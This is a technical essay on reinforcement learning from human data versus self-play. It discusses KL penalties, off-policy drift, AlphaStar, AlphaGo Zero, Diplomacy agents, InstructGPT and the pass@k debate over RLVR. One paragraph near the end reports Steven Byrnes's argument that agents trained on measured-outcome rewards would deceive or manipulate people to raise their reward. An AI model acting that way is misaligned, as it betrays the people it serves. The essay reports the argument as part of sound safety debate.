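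Lambert traces adaptive penalties to the original paper on PPO, the RL algorithm that both Ziegler and InstructGPT used. That paper included a variant that doubled or halved the penalty strength to stay near a target. He says practice has since returned to a small fixed value, such as the 0.05 in the Allen Institute's open training code, or to no penalty.

### Dropping the penalty in 2025 and 2026

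RLVR made it much more common to leave the penalty out. According to Lambert, developers of reasoning models often dropped it because it held back learning. In one run he calls healthy, the Allen Institute's OLMo-2-7B went from pretraining to RLVR with no SFT and with λ = 0. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated.

His explanation is that automatic checks are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, so the penalty has less to protect against. The shape of the reward probably matters as well. Reward-model scores are continuous, so one response normally scores highest, and an unpenalized policy can increase its reward by concentrating on it. With a right-or-wrong check, thousands of differently worded responses can all earn the full reward of 1, and an unpenalized policy can keep producing all of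 them without losing reward. The collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe therefore follows from the objective with reward-model scores but not with right-or-wrong checks.

Newer agentic models, which use tools over many steps, have mostly continued in this direction. *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model built for long software-engineering tasks. Lambert reports that its developers removed the penalty outright, "to accelerate RL improvement". He also says Moonshot AI used neither a penalty nor a reference policy in its recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3.

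*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative case because the team tried the penalty before rejecting it. They trained open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters to carry out tasks through a computer's command line, with rewards based only on the outcome. RL raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 20.5% to 29.6%, but runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. Lambert, a co-author, says that a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it (λ = 0). His lecture doesn't give figures for either effect, so it is hard to say how close the decision was.

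Episode length may partly explain why the penalty is a problem for agents. Ziegler's policies wrote 24 tokens at a time, while a TMax episode can run to 65,536. If a policy drifts by only 0.001 nats per token, the total over an episode of that length is about 66 nats. With λ = 0.05 and a penalty summed over the whole episode, the agent loses 3.3 units of reward, over three times what it would get for a success worth 1. Averaging the penalty over tokens would avoid this, but would hardly restrain the policy on the few tokens where it makes an important decision.

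### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

Lambert argues that the main danger in these agentic runs is drift from the policy that generated the training samples, more than drift from the starting model. Large training systems generate samples and update the model on different machines at the same time, so the model has already changed by the time the trainer receives an episode. The software that generates text also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on it. The update therefore learns from actions that the current policy might not have taken, and errors build up over long episodes. Lambert says that in TMax, instability was absent below five assistant turns and grew past ten.

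AlphaStar also learned from games played by earlier versions of its policy, because its games ran on separate machines from its learner. Vinyals and colleagues observe that with so many possible actions, the current and earlier policies are very unlikely to match over many steps. They corrected for this by weighting each update by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the agent took it, capped at 1. AlphaStar had a separate mechanism for staying close to human play, but the 2026 recipes have kept only a mechanism for handling old samples.

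Ivison and colleagues use a version of PPO called DPPO. Standard PPO limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, but this ratio is misleading for rare tokens. A rise from 0.001 to 0.003 barely changes the policy but gives a ratio of 3, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 changes it a great deal but gives a ratio of only 1.8. DPPO instead uses the difference in probability, which is 0.002 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, and leaves the token out of the update when the difference is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi use related rules that also leave out such tokens.

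Ivison and colleagues also reduced instability by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, sampling more attempts per task, and making the simulated computers more reliable. More reliable computers could be the difference between a collapse at 300 steps and smooth training to 1,000. Since they helped so much, the collapses probably had little to do with how far the model had moved from its starting point.

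A limit of this kind restricts each update but not the total distance, so a policy can move very far from its starting point in many small, permitted steps. These recipes are therefore connected to human behavior during RL only through the weights that RL starts from, as AlphaGo was in 2016.

### How far RL moves without a penalty

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on new tasks. As Lambert summarizes the results, when both methods reached the same performance on the new task, the RL model had moved less from the original model and had forgotten fewer of its earlier abilities. Forgetting increased with KL divergence from the original model, which accounted for 96% of the variation.

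This happens because RL only reinforces things the model already does, while supervised fine-tuning covers new data that may look nothing like what the model would have written. It is surprising at first because fine-tuning minimizes the kind of KL that covers everything in the data, and RL minimizes the kind that concentrates on a few options. Suppose options 2 and 3 in the earlier example both had a reward of 2. The reference policy picks option 2 five times as often as option 3, so RL would mostly reinforce option 2, and a policy that always picked it would have a divergence of 1.4. A fine-tuning dataset in which people always chose option 3 would push the divergence to 3.0 for the same reward. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the parts of RL separately. Training on the model's own samples accounted for the whole difference, and penalizing its bad samples had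 no discernible effect.

Lambert pairs this with a 2025 experiment by Chu and colleagues, in which models learned to navigate with directions such as "north" and "east" and were then tested on "left" and "right". RL raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%.

The claim that RL moves a model less than supervised fine-tuning does is relative, and it sets no upper bound on how far a long RL run will move the model. The effect also depends on the model learning from its own current samples. Long agentic runs meet this condition less and less well, because their samples come from slightly older, slightly different versions of the model. The limits on sampling drift may therefore help keep the model near its starting point as well as prevent collapse, though neither the TMax results nor Lambert's lecture tests this directly.

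## What the human data contributes

If RL can move a policy a long way in many small steps, it might be able to start from random weights and learn everything from reward, with no human data. Researchers have tried this in StarCraft, Go and Diplomacy, with very different results, because human data serves two purposes. It brings a policy to the point where it sometimes earns a reward, which search and computation can sometimes do instead. It also teaches the conventions a policy needs to cooperate with people, which self-play has no way to find.

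### StarCraft without human data

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of human data in a simplified version of AlphaStar's training. The agents played on one map, and both sides always played the same one of the game's three races. They trained for 10 billion steps against themselves and their earlier versions, without the league's specialist opponents. Each agent then played 11,000 games against a fixed set of test opponents to get an Elo rating. A bigger gap between two ratings means a more one-sided match.

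| Training | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| RL with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitation-trained weights | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus human strategy statistics | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0, the game's "very easy" bot 418 and its "elite" bot 603. So RL without human data produced an agent rated well below the very easy bot.

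RL from the imitation-trained weights did much better than RL without human data, but ended only 84 points above the agent trained only by imitation. With the KL penalty, RL's gain over imitation grew to 464 points. The last 140 points came from strategy statistics. For each game, the training system drew a summary of a human replay, listing the first 20 buildings and units the player built and what the player had during the game. The agent saw this summary and sometimes earned a bonus for following it. Human data added 1,391 points in total, and more than a third of that came from using it during RL as well as before.

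Ten billion steps is a short run for AlphaStar. Each learner in the full system processed 50,000 steps per second, so a run of that length takes a little over two days, while the final agents trained for 44 days. An agent without human data might have improved a lot with more time. The test opponents had also learned partly from human data, so the ratings could be a little unfair to an agent with an unusual style, but that hardly explains a rating below the very easy bot.

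Vinyals and colleagues explain this by the same exploration problem that the KL penalty addresses. AlphaStar has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and even an agent that chose correctly 99% of the time would get all 1,000 steps of a sequence right only about four times in 100,000 attempts.

People can also guide exploration through the reward. OpenAI Five, which beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, learned from rewards that its designers wrote by hand, using their knowledge of what progress in the game looks like. It did not need human games to copy.

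### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero used search to get past the same obstacle. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network that suggests moves and predicts the winner. In each position of a self-play game, MCTS ran 1,600 simulations guided by the network, and the moves it chose were usually much stronger than the network's own suggestions. The network was then trained to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, which made the next round of searches stronger. This is close to behavior cloning, except that the network imitates the program's own search instead of a human expert.

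Learning can start from random play in Go because the rules give every finished game a winner, however badly both sides played, so even the first games provide some information. In StarCraft, a player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings, which random agents presumably almost never do.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours and 4.9 million self-play games, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, using 4 specialized chips against AlphaGo Lee's 48.

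The 100–0 score overstates how much the program gained from dropping human games, because the network had changed too. When Silver and colleagues trained different network designs on the same data, a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added around another 600. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, finished 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, so the design could account for most of that gap.

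AlphaGo Master is a better comparison. It used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero, but it also used human games and hand-designed input features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, and the 40-day AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. Human data therefore didn't prevent superhuman play, though it may have limited it somewhat. The match can't separate the effect of the human games from that of the hand-designed features.

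Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture only to predict human moves. It played better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves. But AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours, so imitation in Go mostly just saves a day of training.

### Diplomacy against one opponent and against six

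Diplomacy is a board game about war in Europe in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers and need 18 to win. Players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another unit's move, even if that unit belongs to another player, and players can rarely make progress without such support. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to cooperate through their moves alone.

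*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called DORA that was trained without human games, although a turn in Diplomacy can offer more than 10^20 possible actions. On each turn, one network proposes a short list of actions for every player. A search then looks for an approximate equilibrium among them, a set of choices from which no player would gain by switching alone. This network and a second one, which estimates the value of positions, both learn from the result.

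The proposal network can overlook good actions. In one game against a human, Austria had more than 4 million legal actions, and only two would dislodge a French army that threatened it. DORA therefore takes actions that already look good, changes the orders of a few neighboring units, and keeps a change that improves the result. In the two-player version of the game, this raised the agent's Elo rating from 927 to 1,023, whereas trying random legal actions raised it only to 956. Better search thus gave DORA some of the benefit that AlphaStar got from human data.

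DORA learned the two-player version, France against Austria, without human data and reached superhuman play. In 26 games against five strong human players, including the one ranked first on a popular site, it won 87% of the points, or 78% after a correction for luck.

With seven players, the same method produced a much weaker agent. Bakhtin and colleagues tested one copy of an agent against six copies of another, so an agent as strong as its opponents would score about 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent built on human games. The "human-started" agent used nearly the same training method as DORA, but its networks first learned from human games, and the resulting human policy kept proposing the candidate actions throughout self-play.

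| One copy of | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA did well when it filled most of the seats and generally did badly when it filled only one. A single copy scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a weaker agent trained by imitation. But when Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA again with a different random seed, the two versions learned incompatible ways of playing, and one copy of either scored only 3% to 8% against six copies of the other.

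Results against human players were similar. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a tournament in which each game had one agent and six people. DORA's average score was 13% over 50 games, which placed it 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five. An agent whose self-play stayed close to a human policy came first.

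DORA also learned a style of play that people don't use. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) reports that DORA correctly predicted only 29.1% of human players' orders. The agent that started from human data predicted 37.8%, which is still poor.

The benefit of starting from human data also faded with further training. The human-started agent's score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. In a variant where self-play could also change the policy that proposed actions, the score after 100,000 updates was 20.5%, compared with 34.3% for the agent with fixed human proposals. Continued self-play made these agents worse partners and opponents for human-like players.

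### Why cooperation needs human data

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. If u(π, σ) is the first player's expected result when it uses policy π and its opponent uses σ, the best result it can guarantee is

$$v=\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)$$

A policy that achieves v does at least that well against any opponent. Several policies may achieve v, but they all give the same guarantee, so it doesn't matter which one self-play finds. In a balanced game, v means not losing on average. The formula for v doesn't include human conventions, so an agent can reach v without seeing a human game.

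The guarantee assumes enough memory and computation, so StarCraft can be a two-player zero-sum game and still need human data in practice. A perfect policy exists regardless of human data, but AlphaStar could not have found it from scratch with the training it had. Vinyals and colleagues give a second reason for using human data, which is to make the agent robust against the ways people are likely to play. This matters for any imperfect agent, because its limited training can prepare it for only some opponents.

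A cooperative game can have several equally good equilibria, and self-play may not find the one humans use. Suppose two allies each choose one of two provinces to attack, and both score 1 if they choose the same one and 0 if they don't. Both attacking the northern province is an equilibrium, and so is both attacking the southern one. Self-play settles on one of them more or less by chance. If human players always attack the southern province, an agent that learned to attack the northern one scores 0 with them, even though it plays perfectly with copies of itself. With ten independent choices of this kind, self-play would match the human convention on all of them in about one of 1,000 runs. More self-play training doesn't help, because the agent already gets the maximum reward.

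In Diplomacy, a supporting order only works if it exactly matches the move it supports, so many choices depend on players coordinating. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest in their 2021 paper that DORA and the human-based agents had different conventions for these choices. Agents from DORA's two runs also did not play well together, which is strong evidence for this explanation.

The number of players matters less than the need to coordinate. Self-play agents have beaten top professionals at six-player poker, where players have little reason to help one another. Dota 2 has two teams of five, but OpenAI Five's agents shared all their information, so it was effectively a two-player game. Some methods try to train agents to cooperate with people without human data. According to the 2022 paper by Bakhtin and colleagues, these have had some success in simplified settings but have not been competitive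 with humans in large-scale ones.

The same paper gives language as the clearest example. Agents trained from scratch to cooperate by sending each other messages would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero left out

Language models need human data both to get RL started and to keep their output readable. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about one chance in 10^45 of producing a particular ten-token answer, so RL would have nothing to reinforce. Even if it found a private code that earned reward, nobody could read it.

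DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped only SFT, so it is not the language-model version of AlphaGo Zero that its name suggests. As DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 describes, RLVR started directly from a model pretrained on a huge amount of mostly human text. The closest match to R1-Zero in AlphaStar's ablation is therefore RL from imitation-trained weights, rated 1,020, rather than RL without human data, rated 149.

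From that start, RL raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from about 16% to 71%. R1, which was trained with SFT as well as RL, reached about 80%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1-Zero scored 73% and R1 just under 72%. The gap was largest in competitive programming, where R1-Zero's estimated rating on the site Codeforces was about 1,440 and R1's about 2,030.

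Comparing R1 with R1-Zero does not isolate the effect of human demonstrations, because models wrote much of R1's SFT data and its training had further stages. R1-Zero's answers were harder to read and sometimes mixed languages, which was one of DeepSeek's reasons for adding SFT. The comparison does show that a pretrained model can learn to solve hard, checkable problems without example solutions from people. It does not show what would happen without pretraining, which DeepMind tested for Go with AlphaGo Zero.

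### The argument for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard RL textbook, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI depends too much on human data. They think models have nearly exhausted what they can learn from human data in mathematics, coding and science, and that imitation can't take a system beyond what people already know. In their view, a model trained a few centuries ago to reason like people would have reasoned about physics with the ideas of the time. They want agents to learn mainly from their own interactions with the world, with rewards based on measured results, such as a user's sleep or exam scores, rather than on a person's judgment of whether an action looks good.

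The best recent example for the argument that agents can learn mostly from their own experience instead of human data is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems in a formal language that a computer can check. It started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated around 100 million more through RL. Formal proof resembles a two-player zero-sum game in that success doesn't depend on human style, since the checker accepts any valid proof. The argument is much weaker for tasks like advising someone or writing for them, because success there depends on what people mean and expect. An agent could learn some of this by interacting with people, but it would still be learning from human data in a different form.

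Andrej Karpathy raised a related objection in October 2025, responding to an interview in which Sutton made a similar case. He accepted that AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch, but thought Go was too simple and closed for the result to carry over to the real world. He also argued that animals don't start from scratch, since evolution gives them a great deal at birth, and that pretraining on human text is a crude practical substitute for what evolution provides.

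In an April 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that they had no workable plan for choosing rewards that would make a powerful agent care about people, and that the rewards they sketched would lead it to deceive or manipulate people whenever that increased its reward. If he is right, human data is also useful because a policy that starts from human behavior inherits some human norms that nobody has to write into the reward. But imitation is a weak safeguard if long RL runs erode the imitated behavior, as self-play did in Diplomacy.

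Attempts to train language models without human data have so far removed much less of it than their names suggest. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a model write and solve its own programming problems, and checked its answers by running code. Nobody supplied problems or solutions for this stage, but the model could write sensible problems only because it had been pretrained on text and code, most of it written by people.

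## How much strength reinforcement learning adds to imitation

AlphaGo, AlphaStar and R1-Zero all began RL from a policy that could already imitate people, so RL's contribution is the difference in strength between that policy and the agent RL produced. In StarCraft the difference was very large, while in Go it was about one amateur rank without search. Language models' scores also rose a great deal, but researchers disagree about whether the models gained new abilities or became more reliable at using those they already had.

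### Why a clone is weaker than the experts it copies

A cloned policy usually plays worse than the people in its training data. One cause is compounding errors. Another is that behavior cloning ignores the consequences of a move. A policy that gives the expert's move a low probability gets the same penalty whether it favored an equally good move or one that loses the game. The clone also learns the expert's move without the thinking behind it. A strong Go player may read many moves ahead before choosing, while AlphaGo's policy network chose in 3 milliseconds without looking ahead.

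Human data also mixes players with different plans. If half the players attack early and half build up an economy, a clone that samples each action separately may begin one plan and continue with the other. In AlphaStar's imitation training, Vinyals and colleagues sometimes included the strategy summaries they also used during RL, which presumably helped.

But imitating a mix of players can also make a clone better than weak players. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60% scatter evenly over six worse ones. A clone that samples from these probabilities finds the best move 40% of the time, like the average player. A clone that always plays the most probable move finds it every time. This second clone is in effect taking a vote, which only helps if the players make different mistakes. If half of them fall for the same trap, it always falls for it too. Strong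 players make fewer scattered mistakes, so a vote among them corrects less.

AlphaStar's imitation-trained agent learned mostly from the top 22% of players and ended up in the top 16%. That is better than the weakest players it copied but below the middle of the group, which is around the top 11%.

### The gains in Go and StarCraft

Silver and colleagues played AlphaGo's RL network against the cloned network it had started from. The RL network used no search and sampled each move from its own probabilities, and it won more than 80% of the games. On their Elo scale, a 79% win rate corresponds to a gap of 230 points, or roughly one amateur dan rank, so a day of self-play added about that much strength.

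The RL network also played Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ranked at 2 amateur dan and ran 100,000 simulations per move. The RL network won 85% of games without using search. Earlier networks trained only by imitation had won 11% against Pachi.

Comparing the 11% and 85% win rates exaggerates the effect of RL, because AlphaGo's clone was also a much better imitator than the earlier networks. The difference between those rates is about 660 Elo points, and RL seems to have added around 240 of them, judging by the match against the clone. By the same arithmetic, the clone was only slightly stronger than Pachi, although it had learned from players of 6 dan and above. These figures are rough, since Elo differences between programs don't add up exactly.

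Part of RL's gain may have come from more consistent play. A clone that samples its moves will sometimes play one to which it gives low probability, and RL makes this rarer by concentrating probability on fewer moves. A match against a clone that always played its most probable move would help to separate this effect from better ranking of moves. Search added more than RL did. AlphaGo running on a single machine won 99% of its games against Pachi, even with Pachi given four free moves at the start.

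Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar against the public on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official matchmaking system, which chose the maps and opponents. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts and had no information about its opponents' identities. The researchers capped its actions per minute so that its peak rate stayed well below human peaks.

| Version | Games per race | Rating | Ranked players below it |
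|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30 | 3,699 on average | 84% |
| After 27 days of league training | 60 | – | 99.5% |
| After 44 days of league training | 30 more | Protoss 6,275; Terran 6,048; Zerg 5,835 | 99.8% |

The final agents started from the ratings that the 27-day agents had earned, so their results rest on 90 new games. That is enough to establish the agents' level but not to compare the races closely. AlphaStar also played anonymously, so opponents couldn't prepare for it, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the test doesn't measure how well it would perform under repeated play.

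Reinforcement learning raised AlphaStar's rating by an average of about 2,350 points over imitation. Not all of this gain came from reward, because human data continued to guide AlphaStar during RL. The scale of training probably explains much of the difference from Go. Each of the league's 12 agents trained on 32 of Google's specialized chips for 44 days, whereas AlphaGo's RL stage lasted one day.

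### What RLHF improved

Ouyang and colleagues measured InstructGPT mainly by asking contractors which of two answers they preferred. The contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples that showed it how to follow instructions, so a better prompt closed part of the gap without any training. The closest equivalent to AlphaGo's 80% win rate against its clone is InstructGPT's 73% against the SFT model.

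Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training, and contractors who had produced none of the training data had preferences similar to those of the contractors who had. Most of the prompts had been written for earlier InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

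Scores on public benchmarks went the other way. These are the results for the largest models, with worked examples in the prompt (higher is better):

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | RL without pretraining steps | RL with pretraining steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
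| HellaSwag (picking a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing ordinary pretraining steps into RL reversed most of the loss in benchmark scores without changing the contractors' preferences much. It helped less when the prompts contained no worked examples. On DROP without examples, the score fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 13.1 after RL, and adding pretraining steps raised it only to 15.2.

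On the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the KL penalty coefficient λ to 2, a hundred times its usual value, but the benchmark scores still didn't recover and the reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on the customer prompts used in RL, so it does little to protect skills those prompts don't require.

The gains were mostly in usefulness as judged by people. The small InstructGPT that contractors preferred to GPT-3 scored 55.9 on HellaSwag and 27.7 on translation, far below GPT-3's 79.1 and 39.9. Accuracy did improve on tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt. InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time on these tasks, against 41% for GPT-3. But even this could reflect a change in behavior more than in knowledge.

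### Scores before and after RL with verifiable rewards

RLVR, which spread from late 2024, raised scores on problems with checkable answers. R1-Zero's jump on the AIME competition is the best-known case. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained small open models with RL directly from their pretrained versions, without SFT. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 84.4% for Qwen3-4B, from 76.0% to 89.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 46.2% to 59.3% for Llama-3.2-3B. On 120 harder AIME problems, Qwen3-4B went from 10.0% to 19.3%. TMax's gain on command-line tasks was similar.

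These numbers measure accuracy on a task with a correct answer, so unlike InstructGPT's, they don't depend on human preferences. But pretrained models often lose points by ignoring the requested format or rambling, and RL quickly fixes this. According to *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), formatting accounts for most of the gain in short RL runs, and longer training adds a modest gain in reasoning.

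### The pass@k test

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* whether RL lets a model solve problems that it couldn't solve before. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Ordinary accuracy is pass@1. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

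$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and RL raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy rises from 2% to 40%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the RL-trained model would solve only the first.

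Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better at small k, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. The table shows results, in percentages, for Qwen2.5-7B over one RL run. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad-level problems.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
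|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, when coverage was nearly unchanged. Further training raised pass@1 by a few points but lowered pass@256 by about four points on Omni-MATH. Narrowing therefore seems to result more from continuing RL for too long than from RL itself.

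Results on individual problems show the same pattern. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 given enough attempts. The RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

One objection is that a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning if it tries often enough. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved in GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. Coding problems are also hard to guess because a program has to pass its tests. Their evidence that the base model was already likely to produce the RL-trained model's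 answers is weaker, because it comes from 16 answers to each of two problems.

A KL penalty didn't preserve coverage either. With λ = 0.001, pass@1 was similar to the unpenalized run's, but pass@128 was much lower. But a model trained to imitate the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had higher coverage than its base model at every k. Imitation can therefore add abilities when the teacher has more than the student, which is the reverse of what usually happened in games.

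### Replies and later evidence

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls. RL typically samples eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, and pass@256 is already practically 100%. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1, but it can't raise pass@256 and may narrow the range of solutions.

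In an experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of training weight on problems the model solved at least seven times out of eight grew from 16% to 64%. Between epochs 5 and 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training problems), average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%. Over the same period, pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

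When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight samples had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They also found that ordinary RL let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, though it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. A problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts would go unsolved in 256 attempts about 77% of the time, so some of the newly solved problems were probably rare successes that RL made common.

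*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the lost coverage to problems the base model rarely solves. On these problems, RL can train the model toward a wrong approach before it has sampled a correct one. The paper's proposed method protects existing coverage but doesn't find new kinds of solution.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 RL-trained models with the reasoning models they started from and split each change in accuracy into three parts. Finishing means completing an answer before the token limit. Reliability is accuracy on the answers the model finishes. Reach is success on problems where all eight of the base model's attempts finished and failed, minus the losses in the other direction. Suppose a base model finishes half of its answers and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 40%. If RL teaches it to finish 90% of its answers at the same accuracy,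 the score rises to 72% without any gain in the model's knowledge.

With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, whether models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the change. On problems where RL had helped models finish within 4,000 tokens, the RL-trained models scored 68% and the base models 44%, but the base models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. In 16 of the 20 cases, the base model already finished nearly all its answers within the limit used in training. Reliability on physics problems rose in all 16, by about three percentage points on average.

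Solving problems beyond the base model's ability added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only an RL-trained model had solved, about five held up when Yang resampled or read the answers. A problem counted as beyond the base model after eight failed attempts, which is a lenient standard, so the low figure is fairly strong evidence that RL did not greatly extend what the models could solve. But many of these base models had already learned from the outputs of stronger models, which may have left RL less to add.

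Zhang and colleagues looked for where in an answer RL makes a difference. They let Qwen3-4B write its own answers and substituted the RL-trained version's top token only where the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of RL's gain on AIME. Forcing the base model to open with "Alright", as the RL-trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain on its own. Combining the two models through token substitution also solved more problems in 256 attempts than the RL-trained model, 67.5% against 61.4%. Sharpening the base model's own token probabilities gave no consistent gain on AIME.

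The result is easy to overstate, because each substituted token changes everything the base model writes afterwards, and the substitutions nearly doubled the length of its answers. A weak chess player who took a grandmaster's advice on four moves in a hundred would also win many more games, but we wouldn't conclude that the player already knew how to win them.

The argument that RL adds new ability depends partly on how long solutions are. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL builds complex solutions out of simpler steps the model can already do. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 1,250 attempts, and would probably fail every time in 256 attempts. If RL raises each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. It can then solve a problem it practically couldn't before, though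 it has learned no new steps.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts even randomly chosen tokens would eventually form a correct solution, so the claim that the base model could already solve a problem is only meaningful for a realistic number of attempts, k. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that are absent early in RL and active by the end. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a new feature may only make an old solution more likely.

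In the training runs that researchers have been able to examine, I think most of the gain in accuracy comes from better reliability and time management, and a small part from new ability. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that new ability is most likely to appear at the edge of what the base model can do, which fits Chen's results. The models that Yue, Chen, Yang and Zhang tested have at most 32 billion parameters, so much larger models trained for longer could behave differently.

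### Running the test on a game agent

Yue and colleagues contrast language models with AlphaGo Zero and Atari agents, which kept improving without an obvious ceiling. They suggest that language models differ because they have far more possible actions and start from a pretrained policy that steers them away from anything unfamiliar. They didn't run pass@k on a game agent. AlphaStar and the 2016 AlphaGo would be better comparisons than agents that learn from scratch, because both started from imitation, as language models do.

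One version of the test would have the clone play k games against a fixed opponent and count a success if it won any. AlphaGo's clone won a little under 20% of its games against the RL network, so it would win at least one game in ten nearly 90% of the time. By this measure, the clone could already win, and RL made it win more often. Another hint is that the clone was better than the RL network at proposing moves for AlphaGo's search to explore, much as a base model does better than its RL-trained version when it has many attempts.

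AlphaStar's improvement from reinforcement learning is harder to explain as better sampling. Its clone was in the top 16% of players, and its games involved thousands of decisions, so small improvements in each decision would compound far more than in a 20-step mathematics problem. The clone probably could not have beaten Grandmasters regularly in any realistic number of attempts. A fairer test would restart the clone and the final agent many times from the same saved position, so that one lucky game didn't decide the result.

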